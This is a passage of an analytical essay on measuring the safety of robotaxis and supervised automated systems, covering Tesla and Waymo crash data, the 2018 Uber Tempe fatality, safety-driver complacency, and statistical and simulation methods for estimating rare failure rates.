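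The newest federal data include Tesla cars without monitors. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of Tesla, counts 43 robotaxi crashes since July 2025, 19 with monitors and 24 without. The cars without monitors had driven nearly 2 million miles by the end of September 2026, so they crashed about 12 times per million miles, a rate one third lower than that of cars with monitors in 2025.

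The monitors are unlikely to have made the cars less safe, so probably the software improved, Tesla chose easier trips for the driverless cars, or both. If the monitors prevented crashes in half of the dangerous situations in 2025, h fell from 36 to 12. Motorhead concludes that safety got worse, because the driverless cars had 15 crashes in August and September, after 9 in the previous three months. But the fleet was growing quickly, and monthly counts this small vary a lot by chance.

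The accounts also differ on injuries. Tesla reported no injuries in more than 3.11 million driverless miles up to mid-October, according to AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed*. Motorhead lists a driverless crash in August or September that put someone in hospital. Both reports can be right only if they classify trips or injuries differently.

The median speed before the crashes in the robotaxi file was 1 mph and the highest was 29 mph, according to UA.News' *Tesla Cybercab involved in eight crashes in the US in two months*, which relays figures from Electrek. That file leaves out four crashes of Tesla's new Cybercab with test drivers on board, one of them at 53 mph, which went into a separate federal database for driver-assistance systems.

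Understanding Robots argues that performance with safety drivers doesn't necessarily predict performance without them, and that only large driverless services can show how safe a robotaxi is. The formula supports the first point. The second is a problem for regulators, who would like that evidence before they allow such a service.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's test cars, a modified Volvo XC90, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road outside a crosswalk in Tempe, Arizona. The car had been driving itself for about 19 minutes and was travelling at about 44 mph. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's records and video from a camera that faced the driver.

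| Seconds before impact | Software | Safety driver |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 | Radar detects the woman; the software calls her a vehicle | Has just looked down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "other" and "vehicle" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Calls her a bicycle | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Calls her "other", partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Calls her a bicycle in the car's path, recognizes an emergency and withholds braking | About to look up |
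| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gentle slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Loses control to the driver | Starts to steer left |

The sensors worked, but each time Uber's software reclassified the woman, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object, so it failed to recognize that she was walking steadily across the road. The software also did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, although Uber's drivers met them regularly and trained for them.

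Uber designed the software to withhold hard braking so that the car would not brake violently for dangers that did not exist. If avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s², or a change in braking faster than 5 m/s³, the software waited one second to check that the danger was real or to let the driver act. It gave no alert when the wait began. If braking within those limits could no longer prevent a collision after the wait, the software sounded an alert and slowed the car gently, rather than braking as hard as it could to reduce the impact.

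Removing the one-second wait alone would have helped only a little, and the software needed to recognize the danger earlier. By a rough calculation, braking from 1.2 seconds before impact, within the braking limits then in force, would have cut the impact speed from 39 mph to 30 to 35 mph. Uber later raised the limit on jerk, the rate at which deceleration changes, to 20 m/s³, which would have cut the impact speed to 20 to 25 mph.

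The safety driver was streaming a video on her phone. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the phone, once for 26.5 seconds without a break. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the woman and start to respond in time. It named the driver's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety management as a contributing factor.

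Uber had also removed several protections. The Volvo came with collision warning and automatic braking, but these switched off whenever Uber's software drove, partly because the two radar systems could interfere with each other. Uber had taken the second person out of the car about five months earlier. Supervisors rarely watched the video from the driver-facing cameras. They had still caught 18 drivers breaking the phone rules in less than a year, mostly by checking after someone reported a problem, so the true number was probably higher.

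When protections work independently, their failure rates multiply. If a driver prevents a crash in 80% of dangerous situations and automatic braking prevents one in 70% of those the driver misses, 6% end in a crash, compared with 20% with the driver alone. Uber's design made the driver the main protection in the emergencies where its software limited its response.

The earlier crash record gave little warning, and might even have suggested that the software drove cautiously. Between September 2016 and March 2018, Uber's cars had 37 other crashes and incidents in automated mode, and in 33 of them another vehicle hit the test car. The test car hit something in only two, one of them after the driver had taken over to avoid an oncoming vehicle.

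### Why good automation is hard to supervise

Researchers call poor monitoring of an automated system "automation complacency". The NTSB cites evidence of it from simulated industrial plants, air traffic control, aircraft crashes and the grounding of a passenger ship. People detect failures less reliably when failures are rare, because they have little reason to expect the next one and watching a machine work well is dull.

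This means that r tends to fall as the software improves, rather than being a fixed property of the driver. Suppose an early version of the software has h = 100 per million miles and its drivers rescue 95% of cases, so the crash rate c is 5. A later version has h = 20, but its drivers have relaxed and rescue only 75%, so c is still 5. Although h has fallen by a factor of five, the trial is no safer and the crash record doesn't show the improvement. If r fell below 75%, the later version would crash more often than the early one.

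The Tempe driver, who watched videos at work, had completed the route 73 times in automated mode. One case is weak evidence about drivers in general, and most bored drivers presumably don't go as far as watching videos. But the 18 phone violations and the laboratory research suggest that her inattention wasn't an isolated case.

The safety driver's glances away from the road show roughly how much supervision a distracted driver provides. If a danger appears at a random moment and leaves no time to look up, a driver who looks away 34% of the time can intervene successfully in at most 66% of cases. She can catch more of the dangers that stay visible for several seconds, unless her glances away last just as long.

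Uber's training included a closed course with motorized pedestrian dummies. This can show that drivers know how to take over, but they expect something to happen there, much like the test pilots in Boeing's simulator. Testers could measure r better by giving drivers harmless surprises late in an ordinary shift, such as a signal they must answer, and using cameras to record where they look.

When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car, left Volvo's safety systems on and installed a camera system that alerts drivers who look away for several seconds. It also limited the cars to 25 mph on a one-mile loop near its office. These changes should all reduce harm, but driving slowly on a short loop also tests the software in far fewer of the situations it will face.

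### Replaying a takeover without the driver

After a takeover, engineers want to know whether the car would have crashed without it. They can load the recorded scene into a simulator, start it just before the driver acted, delete the driver's commands and let the software keep driving. If the simulated car hits something, the takeover prevented a crash; otherwise it was probably unnecessary.

They can use these replay results to estimate both unknowns in the rescue formula. Suppose drivers took over 400 times (an invented number) in the 500,000 miles that included Tesla's nine crashes, and replay shows that 30 of those takeovers prevented a crash. That makes 39 dangerous situations, so h, the rate of such situations, is 78 per million miles, and r, the share in which the driver prevented a crash, is 30/39, or 77%.

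The main weakness of a replay is in how it represents other road users. The simplest replay moves them exactly as they moved in the recording, but after the takeover they were reacting to a car under human control. If a safety driver braked and a cyclist then pulled out in front, the replay puts the cyclist in front of a car that never slowed down, producing a crash that a real cyclist might have avoided by waiting. Alternatively, a model of human behaviour can control the other road users. If the simulated people are too good at avoiding crashes, rescues look unnecessary. In the example, a model that left only 10 crashes instead of 30 would halve h to 38 and lower r to 53%. With either method, the simulated scene drifts further from the recording with every second, so a replay of the next second is more reliable than one of the next ten.

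Replay also misses dangers that led to neither a takeover nor a crash, such as a car running a red light at an empty junction while the driver was looking away. Engineers have to search the recordings for those separately.

Volvo's simulation of the Tempe crash shows how assumptions can affect results. It tested what Volvo's safety systems would have done if Uber had left them on, assuming ideal sensors and varying the pedestrian's walking speed and direction in 20 ways. Automatic braking prevented the collision in 17 cases and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. In those 17 cases, the car slowed enough for the pedestrian to walk clear because the simulation had her continue in a straight line at a constant speed. The real pedestrian looked over her shoulder at the car about a second before the impact. If the simulated pedestrian had stopped in fright, the car might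 have hit her in some of these cases.

A physical test supports Volvo's general conclusion. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organization, drove the same model at a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the car either stopped in time or slowed considerably. The dummy also couldn't react as a frightened person might, but the test used real sensors and brakes.

Uber ran its September 2018 software in a simulation of the same crash. The software recognized the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. This is weaker evidence than Volvo's, because Uber's engineers had spent months fixing the faults the crash revealed. Similar crashes that they had not studied would have been a harder test.

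### What driverless records show

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Because no safety driver was on board to intervene, its crash record from those miles is much easier to interpret than one from a supervised trial. The table gives Waymo's own comparison with human drivers, in crashes per million miles.

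| Outcome | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

Waymo counts these crashes regardless of who was at fault. The figures for human drivers come from police reports in the same counties and exclude freeways. Waymo also gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, because dense districts have more crashes.

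For injury crashes, Waymo raises the human benchmark to account for the 32% that people don't report to the police. Without this correction, the benchmark would be about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's rate would still be 74% lower. The serious-injury comparison has no such correction, but it is based on only about 3 Waymo crashes, compared with an expected 58. That is far too few to conclude much about deaths, which are rarer still.

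IIHS separately estimated Waymo's crash rate from federal crash reports for 2021 to 2024. Its researchers removed duplicates and incidents that weren't real crashes, then judged which of the rest a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They counted 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers in the same places. At the human rate, there would have been about 203. The difference would disappear only if the researchers had wrongly dismissed about 140 driverless Waymo crashes, and they dismissed just 577 crashes across all companies, with and without safety drivers. Many people also fail to report crashes that they should, which lowers the recorded human rate and makes the comparison less favorable to Waymo.

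The overall conclusion looks solid, but the exact percentages for individual cities are less consistent and look less reliable. IIHS found 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 71% fewer in Los Angeles and 35% fewer in San Francisco, but 4% more in Austin, where it had little data. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. The two San Francisco estimates cover different years and kinds of crash, and Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that inconsistent police reporting may explain the smaller reduction IIHS found there.

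In *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?*, Zipper (2026) answers that we don't know. A common objection to comparing Waymo with the average human driver is that the bar is too low, because the average includes drunk and exhausted drivers. Waymo replies that it is measuring the effect on today's traffic, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. A rough calculation suggests that Waymo's crash rate would still be lower without impaired drivers in the average, though this doesn't settle whether society should hold machines to a higher standard. If impaired drivers caused 30% of injury crashes while driving 2% of the miles, everyone else's crash rate would be about 71% of the average, and Waymo's would still be about 75% below that.

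Critics also say the driving conditions are easy. Experts told the Los Angeles Times (*L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes*) that the data come from controlled environments with mild weather, and Quartz (2026) notes that the cars use only roads mapped in advance. Waymo replies that the human drivers in its benchmark had the same weather and the same kinds of road. The comparison is therefore fair for those cities, but it gives little information about snow. Waymo also concedes that it can't adjust for the time of day, although crashes are more common late at night.

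Some sceptics suspect companies of underreporting crashes. Waymo answers that federal rules require it to report every crash with an alleged injury or an opened airbag, and that the regulator can investigate gaps. Hiding a crash that injured somebody in another car would also be difficult. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage but other companies don't, which is a more serious gap. IIHS therefore couldn't calculate crash rates for the other companies, and Waymo's results don't show how safe those companies' cars are.

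The Los Angeles Times reports that Waymo's crashes fell from about 57 per million miles in 2023 to fewer than 6 in 2026. Part of that drop must come from the 2025 rule change, which removed many minor incidents from the count.

Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 serious crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 and concluded that Waymo probably couldn't have prevented most of them. Fault is an unreliable measure, though, because when a car brakes for no good reason and gets hit from behind, the driver behind usually takes the blame. Rear-end crashes make up 88 of Waymo's roughly 180 injury crashes and show one of the smallest improvements, 48%. IIHS found that Waymos very rarely run into the car ahead, so in most of the 88, another driver probably hit the Waymo. It would be worth checking how many of those Waymos had braked in a way that a human driver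 wouldn't.

### Failures that crash rates miss

Large services have also encountered situations their developers had not prepared them for, and Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* lists several. Waymo issued one recall after its cars drove into flooded streets and another over closed roads and construction zones. Amazon's robotaxi company Zoox recalled more than a hundred vehicles because they failed to identify smoke. Robotaxis have also broken the rules for school buses and blocked traffic during power cuts, and a malfunction in Wuhan, China, stopped at least 100 of them in the road.

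A safety driver can hide a serious problem without noticing it. At a flooded street, for example, the driver takes over, turns round and continues, and the record shows a routine disengagement. A small trial also can't show what happens when a hundred cars stop at once. Crash rates per mile count failures as separate events, but cars that run the same software can all fail together when they meet the same unusual situation.

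Some of these failures don't cause crashes. In March 2026, a Waymo blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin. The Verge Today points out that such delays rarely appear in the reports that companies must file, so they are missing from Waymo's statistics too.

Road trials can also injure test drivers. BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars* says that a contractor that employs Waymo's test drivers reported 11 injuries in 2025, largely from aggressive braking, and that one driver in Phoenix couldn't work for more than 150 days. Engadget adds that cars often braked for debris that wasn't there. Uber reduced this kind of unnecessary intervention by making its software wait a second, but the delay also weakened protection in a real emergency. A trial should therefore count both unnecessary hard braking and late braking for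 real dangers, or engineers can improve one figure by making the other worse.

### Remote staff

Remote staff do one of two jobs. In remote assistance, a person advises the software, for instance on how to get past an obstacle, but the software still drives. In remote driving, the person steers, brakes and accelerates over a data link.

Tesla lets remote operators drive its robotaxis, and Motorhead found five crashes that happened while one was driving. In four of them, the robotaxi had stopped or couldn't continue by itself. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* describes two such crashes. In July 2025, a monitor in the car asked for help, and the remote operator sped up, mounted a curb and hit a metal fence. In January 2026, another remote operator drove into a construction barricade at about 9 mph.

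The rescue formula needs an extra term for such cases:

c = h(1 − r) + s

where s is the rate of crashes that the supervisors themselves cause. Five of Tesla's 43 crashes would belong to s. Tesla reported all five with its automated system as "verified engaged", and two of the reports didn't mark a remote operator in the field meant for it, so only the written descriptions reveal who was driving.

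Motorhead contrasts this with more than 2,700 crash reports from Waymo and Zoox, none of which describes a remote operator driving at the time. This is good evidence that remote driving causes few if any of their crashes, but weak evidence that their remote staff make few mistakes. If a remote adviser wrongly tells the software that a lane is open, the software is still driving, so a resulting crash looks like the software's error.

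Crash reports also don't show how busy remote staff are. Suppose one person looks after 20 cars, each of which needs two minutes of help every two hours. That person is busy a third of the time, and most requests get a quick answer. But if a power cut knocks out the traffic lights and all 20 cars ask for help at once, the last one waits 38 minutes, perhaps in the middle of a junction. Testers could measure this without endangering anyone by sending simulated requests from a whole fleet to real remote staff.

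## How many trials a safety claim needs

A mechanism that fails one time in ten has a 28% chance of passing 12 trials in a row. A clean test record is therefore weak evidence of safety unless it covers many trials. Testing for the rarest and worst failures often takes an impractical number of trials, so researchers use simulation to supplement a small number of real ones.

### Trials without a failure

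Suppose a mechanism fails with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent. The probability of n successes in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this probability 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a mechanism has no failures in n independent trials, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is close to 3/n when n is large. A mechanism with a failure rate above the bound would have had less than a 5% chance of completing all n trials without a failure. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is very close to −3.

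| Trials, all successful | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
| --- | --- |
| 12 | 22% |
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

The humanoid robot that worked beside electrical switches made no forbidden contact in 12 rounds, but with so few rounds, its true contact rate could still be higher than one in five rounds.

To show a failure rate below 1%, a tester needs 299 trials if none fails but 473 if one does. Starting again after a failure and reporting only the eventual clean series can make a mechanism appear safer than it is. A mechanism that fails 1% of the time has a 5% chance of completing a series of 299 trials without a failure, but a 22% chance of doing so at least once in five series. Testers should therefore fix the number of trials in advance or use a method designed for early stopping. *Physical AI* describes a sequential test for comparing two robot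 policies that needs up to 32% fewer trials than its alternatives while controlling the error rate.

Comparing two policies can take even more trials than establishing a simple bound. According to the same survey, distinguishing a success rate of 60% from one of 70% takes about 356 trials per policy, with a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

### Hundreds of millions of miles

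The same calculation applies to road deaths, with each mile as a trial. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) uses the 2013 US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles. Self-driving cars would have to drive that far without a death to show that they are no deadlier than human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years.

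The table shows their results for three kinds of event and three claims, all at 95% confidence.

| | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human rate per 100 million miles | 1.09 | 77 | 190 |
| Miles to show a rate no higher, if no such event occurs | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Miles to estimate that rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
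| Miles to show a rate 20% lower, with 80% power | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The last row is the most relevant to a claim that the cars are safer than people. The distance required depends heavily on how much safer they are. Showing a 5% reduction in deaths would take 215 billion miles. By the same formula, showing that the cars halve injuries would take only about 16 million miles, a tenth of what a 20% reduction requires.

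Kalra and Paddock conclude that test driving alone can't demonstrate that self-driving cars are safe before they go on sale. This is still true for deaths. For injuries, a large fleet can now drive enough miles to demonstrate safety, as Waymo's 271.3 million driverless miles show, but Waymo needed a working taxi service to collect them. Kalra and Paddock's calculation also treats the human death rate as fixed, although it fell from 1.73 to 1.09 per 100 million miles between 1994 and 2013.

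### When the software changes

The miles a car drives are evidence about the software it was running. Lambertenghi and colleagues note that software changes can require new evidence, and developers change their software often. If the imagined fleet of 100 cars, which covers about 22 million miles a year, changes software every month, each version drives about 1.8 million miles. Even with no deaths, that is only enough to show that the version's death rate is below about 164 per 100 million miles, or 150 times the human rate.

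Restarting the mile count after every update would be too strict, because a new passenger screen, for example, is unlikely to affect braking. But someone has to justify counting the miles driven before the update, which is harder for a learned driving program because retraining can change its behaviour in situations the engineers didn't mean to affect. A bug fix can also introduce a different fault. One reasonable compromise is to keep the old miles for the parts of the system that did not change and rerun the tests most likely to reveal a new problem.

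### Many trials with few operators

The formulas so far assume independent trials. Trials by the same operator usually aren't independent, because someone who misreads an alert once is likely to misread it again. Let ρ be the correlation between the results of two trials by the same operator. If each operator does m trials, the variance of the overall average is larger than it would be with independent trials by a factor called the design effect:

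design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Suppose 20 operators each do 25 trials and ρ is 0.1. The design effect is 1 + 24 × 0.1 = 3.4, so the 500 trials are equivalent to 500/3.4, or about 147, independent ones. If none of the 500 failed, the upper bound on the failure rate is roughly 2%, rather than the 0.6% that 500 independent trials would give.

More trials with the same people help surprisingly little.

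| Operators | Trials each | Total trials | Effective trials at ρ = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 25 | 500 | 147 |
| 20 | 100 | 2,000 | 183 |
| 100 | 5 | 500 | 357 |
| 500 | 1 | 500 | 500 |

With 20 operators and ρ = 0.1, the effective number of trials cannot exceed 20/ρ, or 200, however many trials each operator completes. Spreading the same 500 trials over 100 operators raises the effective number far more than quadrupling the trials done by the original 20.

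If no operator fails, the tester also can't estimate ρ from the results, because they are all identical and contain no information about how much operators differ. The tester then has to take ρ from an earlier study or from a graded measure such as reaction time. A safer option, which doesn't require a value for ρ, is to count each operator as one trial. If 20 randomly chosen operators each complete 25 trials without a failure, the tester can say with 95% confidence that no more than 13.9% of such operators would fail at least once in 25 trials. This is a weaker claim than the 2% bound.

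Robot trials can also cluster by session. In *Practice Is Not Free* (2026), a robot practised with a cube in three sessions under one condition and two under another. Every session in the first condition had a higher success rate than every session in the second. There are ten ways to choose which two of the five sessions belong to the second condition, so even this perfect separation gives a p-value of 0.1, above the usual threshold of 0.05. With one more session in the second condition, the p-value could have been as low as 0.05. Five of the six human interventions in that condition came from a single session, so treating all six as independent would have exaggerated the evidence.

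Researchers can reduce this dependence in robots by resetting them between attempts, which they can't do with human operators. The benchmark in *Benchmarking Real-World Robotic Manipulation through Stochastic Challenges* (2026) resets both the robot's software and the task, so it is more reasonable to treat repeated attempts as independent. It also draws scenes at random and averages over them, because a hundred attempts in one kitchen mostly measure performance in that kitchen.

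### Making rare events common

Most simulated driving is uneventful, so even a fast simulator spends nearly all its time on situations that provide no information about crashes. Importance sampling makes dangerous events more common in the simulation, then adjusts the results to reflect how often those events really occur. Suppose a car cuts in sharply on 1 trip in 1,000, and the tested car crashes in 2% of those cases. An ordinary simulation would average one crash per 50,000 trips. If the simulator makes the cut-in happen on half of all trips, it averages one crash per 100 trips. The tester then counts each crash as 0.001/0.5 = 0.002 of a crash, which gives the correct rate of one per 50,000 trips.

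In general, let P(x) be the natural probability of a simulated trip x and q(x) its probability in the altered simulation. The estimated crash rate after n trips is

(1/n) · sum over the trips that end in a crash of P(x)/q(x)

The method works best when a trip involves few random choices. Over a long drive with many cars, each altered choice multiplies the weight P(x)/q(x) by another factor, and the weights can become so uneven that a few crashes dominate the estimate. Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021) avoided this in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* by altering less than 2% of the manoeuvres near the tested car. Almost all of their simulated cars drove as people did in recordings from Michigan. The simulator sometimes chose a more dangerous manoeuvre for a nearby car, but only when that car had a chance to cause a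 crash.

In tests of two simulated driving programs on 400-metre stretches, estimating the first program's crash rate to within about 30% took 43.9 million ordinary tests but only 87,400 altered ones, about 500 times fewer. For the second program, the number of tests fell from 141 million to 23,200, about 6,000 times fewer.

In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) trained a neural network to choose which manoeuvres to alter. They used only critical moments for training, because the useful information gets lost among uneventful ones. In a two-lane highway scenario, this cut the number of tests needed from 190 million to an average of 91,000. Crashes were about 20,000 times as common as in natural traffic, so each one counted, on average, as roughly one 20,000th of a crash. The researchers also used this kind of traffic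 in vehicle-in-the-loop tests, with a real car on two closed tracks.

These savings depend on three assumptions.

The natural probabilities must be right. Feng and colleagues call their estimates unbiased, meaning that they agree on average with those from their simulation of natural traffic. Any error in that simulation therefore carries over in full to the estimates. The 2021 version used only recordings from dry highways in daylight, assumed that cars choose their manoeuvres independently, and made every lane change take one second, so its crash rates describe a simplified highway in good weather.

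The simulator also needs a rough model of what is dangerous for the tested car. Since the car's software is usually secret, Feng and colleagues used a stand-in model to predict how the car would react. If the real car has a weakness that the stand-in lacks, the simulator won't make the situations that expose it more common. The estimate remains correct on average, but most test series will miss those crashes and give a crash rate that is too low. *Adaptive Safety Evaluation for Connected and Automated Vehicles with Sparse Control Variates* (2022) addresses this mismatch by adding a statistical correction to importance sampling, and *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) does so by adapting the test environment to the vehicle.

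Finally, reweighting works only if the chance of a crash in a given situation does not depend on how often the situation occurs. This is true of most software but not of people. Suppose a safety driver catches 95% of emergencies when one occurs every few minutes, but only 75% when one occurs every few months. A simulator experiment with frequent emergencies would record a miss rate of 5%, while the rate on the road would be 25%. Reweighting would correct the number of emergencies but not the miss rate, so the estimated crash rate would be a fifth of the true one.

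### Correcting simulated runs with a few real ones

Another way to stretch real trials is to run many scenarios in simulation and repeat a random selection of them in reality. The pairs show how far the simulator is off, and the tester corrects the simulated average accordingly:

estimate = mean of the simulated results + mean of (real − simulated) on the pairs

For example, suppose 10% of 1,000 simulated runs fail. The tester repeats 50 of them on the real machine, and 8 fail there, compared with 7 in simulation. That difference of 1 in 50 adds 2 percentage points to the simulated rate, so the estimate is 12%. The real trials alone would have given 16%. The lower figure is more plausible because 14% of those 50 scenarios failed in simulation, compared with 10% overall, which suggests that they were harder than average.

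The gain depends on r, the correlation between the simulated and real results of the same scenario. A tester can also multiply the simulated results by a weight chosen to minimize the variance of the estimate. If both kinds of result vary equally and simulated runs are unlimited, the plain correction gives an estimate with 2(1 − r) times the variance of one based on the real trials alone. With the best weight, the factor is 1 − r².

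| Correlation r | Variance with the plain correction | Variance with the best weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 200% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 75% |
| 0.7 | 60% | 51% |
| 0.9 | 20% | 19% |

If simulated and real results have a correlation of 0.9, giving the simulator the best weight makes each real trial worth about five trials without it. The unweighted correction is worse than ignoring the simulator if the correlation is zero. With k extra simulated runs and n pairs of real and simulated trials, the best weight reduces the variance to 1 − r² · k/(k + n) of its original value, where r is the correlation. At a correlation of 0.9, 900 extra simulated runs and 100 pairs would leave 27% of the variance, compared with 19% for an unlimited number of simulated runs.

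*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) applied the plain correction to a robot arm that picked up toy kitchen items. A program trained to put a tomato on a plate had to handle about 120 other objects. The correlation was 0.72, and using 60 pairs plus up to 700 simulated objects reduced the number of real trials needed by over 25%. A more general program, with a correlation of 0.59, needed over 20% fewer. These savings are smaller than one might expect from the table, partly because the researchers used conservative confidence intervals that remain valid for small samples.

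The correlation depended largely on one of the general program's four starting positions, which was difficult both in simulation and in reality. When Badithela and colleagues left that position out, the correlation fell from 0.59 to about −0.05 and the method saved no trials. The simulator distinguished the hard position from the easy ones but did not predict which attempts from the easy ones would fail. For the same reason, the correlation of 0.89 that Xiao and colleagues found between average success rates does not mean that the correction would work as well as the last row of the table suggests.

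The experiment also departed from the method's main assumption, that the pairs are a random sample of all the scenarios. The extra simulated objects came from a separate online collection because no large set of real objects with matching digital models exists. If those objects are easier to grasp, the simulated average is too high, and researchers can't detect this from the pairs, which include none of those objects.

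Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, used the best weight and achieved a much larger reduction in the number of real trials needed for driving. They had 138 recorded drives through intersections, each with a simulated copy, and 781 further simulations. For the distance to the nearest other vehicle, the variance of the estimate fell by 82.9%, making it as precise as an estimate from 807 real drives alone. With a four-legged robot, the correlation between real and simulated results was only 0.07, and the variance fell by less than 1%. Training a program to predict the real result from the simulated one raised the correlation to 0.62, but used up 50 of the 200 pairs, so the variance still fell by only about 6%.

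The driving result is impressive but has limited value for a safety claim because it describes an average distance, not the rare close calls. Luo and colleagues acknowledge this limit.

Robot researchers still use the approach. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) applies the plain correction with simulated scenes reconstructed from real ones. But better scoring can save more trials than simulation does. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a review of research on robot hands, reports that pairing saves at most a quarter of real trials, while a sequential test that grades progress instead of recording success or failure saves about 45%. In one comparison, 18 graded trials established a difference that would have taken 80 pass-or-fail trials. Safety tests could similarly record how close the machine came to a person, although estimating a collision rate from near misses requires a further assumption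 about how the two are related.

### Hazards that the simulator cannot produce

Suppose flooded streets cause a car to fail on one in 500 real trips, and the simulator has no floods. A tester who drives 100 of the scenarios on real roads has an 82% chance of seeing no such failure. The correction is then zero, and the estimate is just the simulated failure rate. If the simulated runs also had no failures, the results don't vary, and a method that calculates uncertainty from that variation will give an estimate of zero with no uncertainty.

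Badithela and colleagues also warn that intervals based on an estimated variance can be too narrow when there are few pairs. Their own intervals would stay wide in the flood example. The 100 real trips without a failure are, on their own, consistent with a failure rate of up to about 3%, and no number of simulated trips without floods can safely lower that figure.

Importance sampling fails more completely, because it can only make events more common if they are already in the simulator. Programs that search a simulator for failures have the same limit. *Physical AI* points out that their findings depend on the simulator's physics and its model of disturbances. Such a search can expose a problem but doesn't show how often it would occur.

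Testers can make better use of scarce field trials by aiming some at conditions the simulator leaves out, such as standing water, worn brakes or a poor video link. They should report these trials separately, because deliberately difficult trials don't represent ordinary use and would distort the correction.

### Operators who change with experience

All of these methods estimate a fixed failure rate, but an operator's failure rate can change over time. For example, new operators might respond correctly to 95% of alerts, but to only 80% after a year of nuisance alerts. A trial with 1,000 alerts in the first month might estimate the miss rate at 5%, give or take 1.4 percentage points before adjusting for the design effect. A year later, the miss rate would be four times as high. A larger trial in the first month would narrow the margin of error but would not detect this increase.

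Pairing is also harder with people than with robots. If the same person meets an emergency in the simulator and then in the field, the second encounter is no longer a surprise. Varying the order balances this effect between the two settings but doesn't remove it. If one person does the simulator trial and another does the field trial, their individual differences weaken the correlation, so pairing saves fewer trials. An operator model avoids both problems, but the pairs then have to correct for errors in the simulated operator as well as the simulated machine. A correction measured with new operators will also be wrong for experienced ones.

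Testers can include experience among the conditions they sample by recruiting people who have done the job for a day, a month and a year, and reporting each group's results separately. They would need enough people in every group, since the design effect limits how much testers can learn from a few operators. Nobody has a year's experience with a new kind of machine, so engineers can measure that group's failure rate only after the machine has entered service.

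## When a simulation result may count as safety evidence

Engineers can use real trials to correct a simulated failure rate only for conditions that both the simulator and the trials cover. For other conditions, they need a reason to trust the simulator itself. They can get one from a credibility assessment, which checks whether a simulation is accurate enough for one particular safety claim.

### The case for simulating

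Some tests would be indefensible with real people, such as sending a child into the road to find out whether a car brakes. Lambertenghi and colleagues point out that road testing also exposes other road users to the failures the tests are meant to find. Simulation makes rare and dangerous situations cheaper to test, and engineers can run many of them at once.

Simulators can also repeat a scenario exactly. If two braking programs drive through real rain on different evenings, one may do better only because it had lighter rain. In a simulator, both can meet the same pedestrian in the same rain.

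Simulation also helps with outcomes too rare to study through real trials alone. The European Commission's 2022 regulation on automated driving gives an indicative target of one death per 10 million hours of operation. Supporting a claim to have met it would take about 30 million hours without a death. These are good reasons to simulate, but they don't show that a particular simulator is accurate.

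### Stating the claim and checking the code

Suppose a manufacturer claims "the car stops for a pedestrian at 40 km/h in rain". This is too vague to check because it doesn't specify how hard it rains, how visible the pedestrian is or how often the car may fail. A testable version might be that, in at least 99% of encounters, a car travelling at 40 km/h in daylight and in rain of 8 to 12 mm per hour stops before it reaches an unobstructed adult crossing at 5 km/h.

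The 2022 regulation requires a car to avoid an unobstructed pedestrian at speeds of up to 60 km/h. If something hides the pedestrian, the car only has to reduce its speed at impact by at least 20 km/h. A car could therefore meet the requirement and still be going 20 km/h when it hits someone who steps out from behind a van.

The formula for the robot that braked for an obstacle also works for the car. With speed v, deceleration b, a delay t before the brakes take full effect, and the distance s at which the software recognizes the pedestrian, the distance left over is

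M = s − vt − v²/2b

At 40 km/h, v is 11.1 m/s. With the invented values s = 25 m, t = 0.6 s and b = 6 m/s², the car travels 6.7 m during the delay and 10.3 m while braking, so it stops 8 m short of the pedestrian.

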